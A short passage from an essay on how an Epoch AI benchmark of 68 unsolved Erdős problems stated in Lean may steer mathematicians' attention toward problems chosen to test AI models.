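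The choice of problems is harder to measure, but it may matter more. In September the research group Epoch AI announced a benchmark of 68 unsolved Erdős problems, chosen by Thomas Bloom and stated in Lean. Companies that want a good score will work on those 68. Over the next few years, researchers could compare how many papers and grants go to problems on such lists with how many go to questions that nobody has put into Lean. If attention shifts towards the lists, free access to the models would not be enough to put mathematicians in charge, because they would be using better tools on questions picked to test the models.
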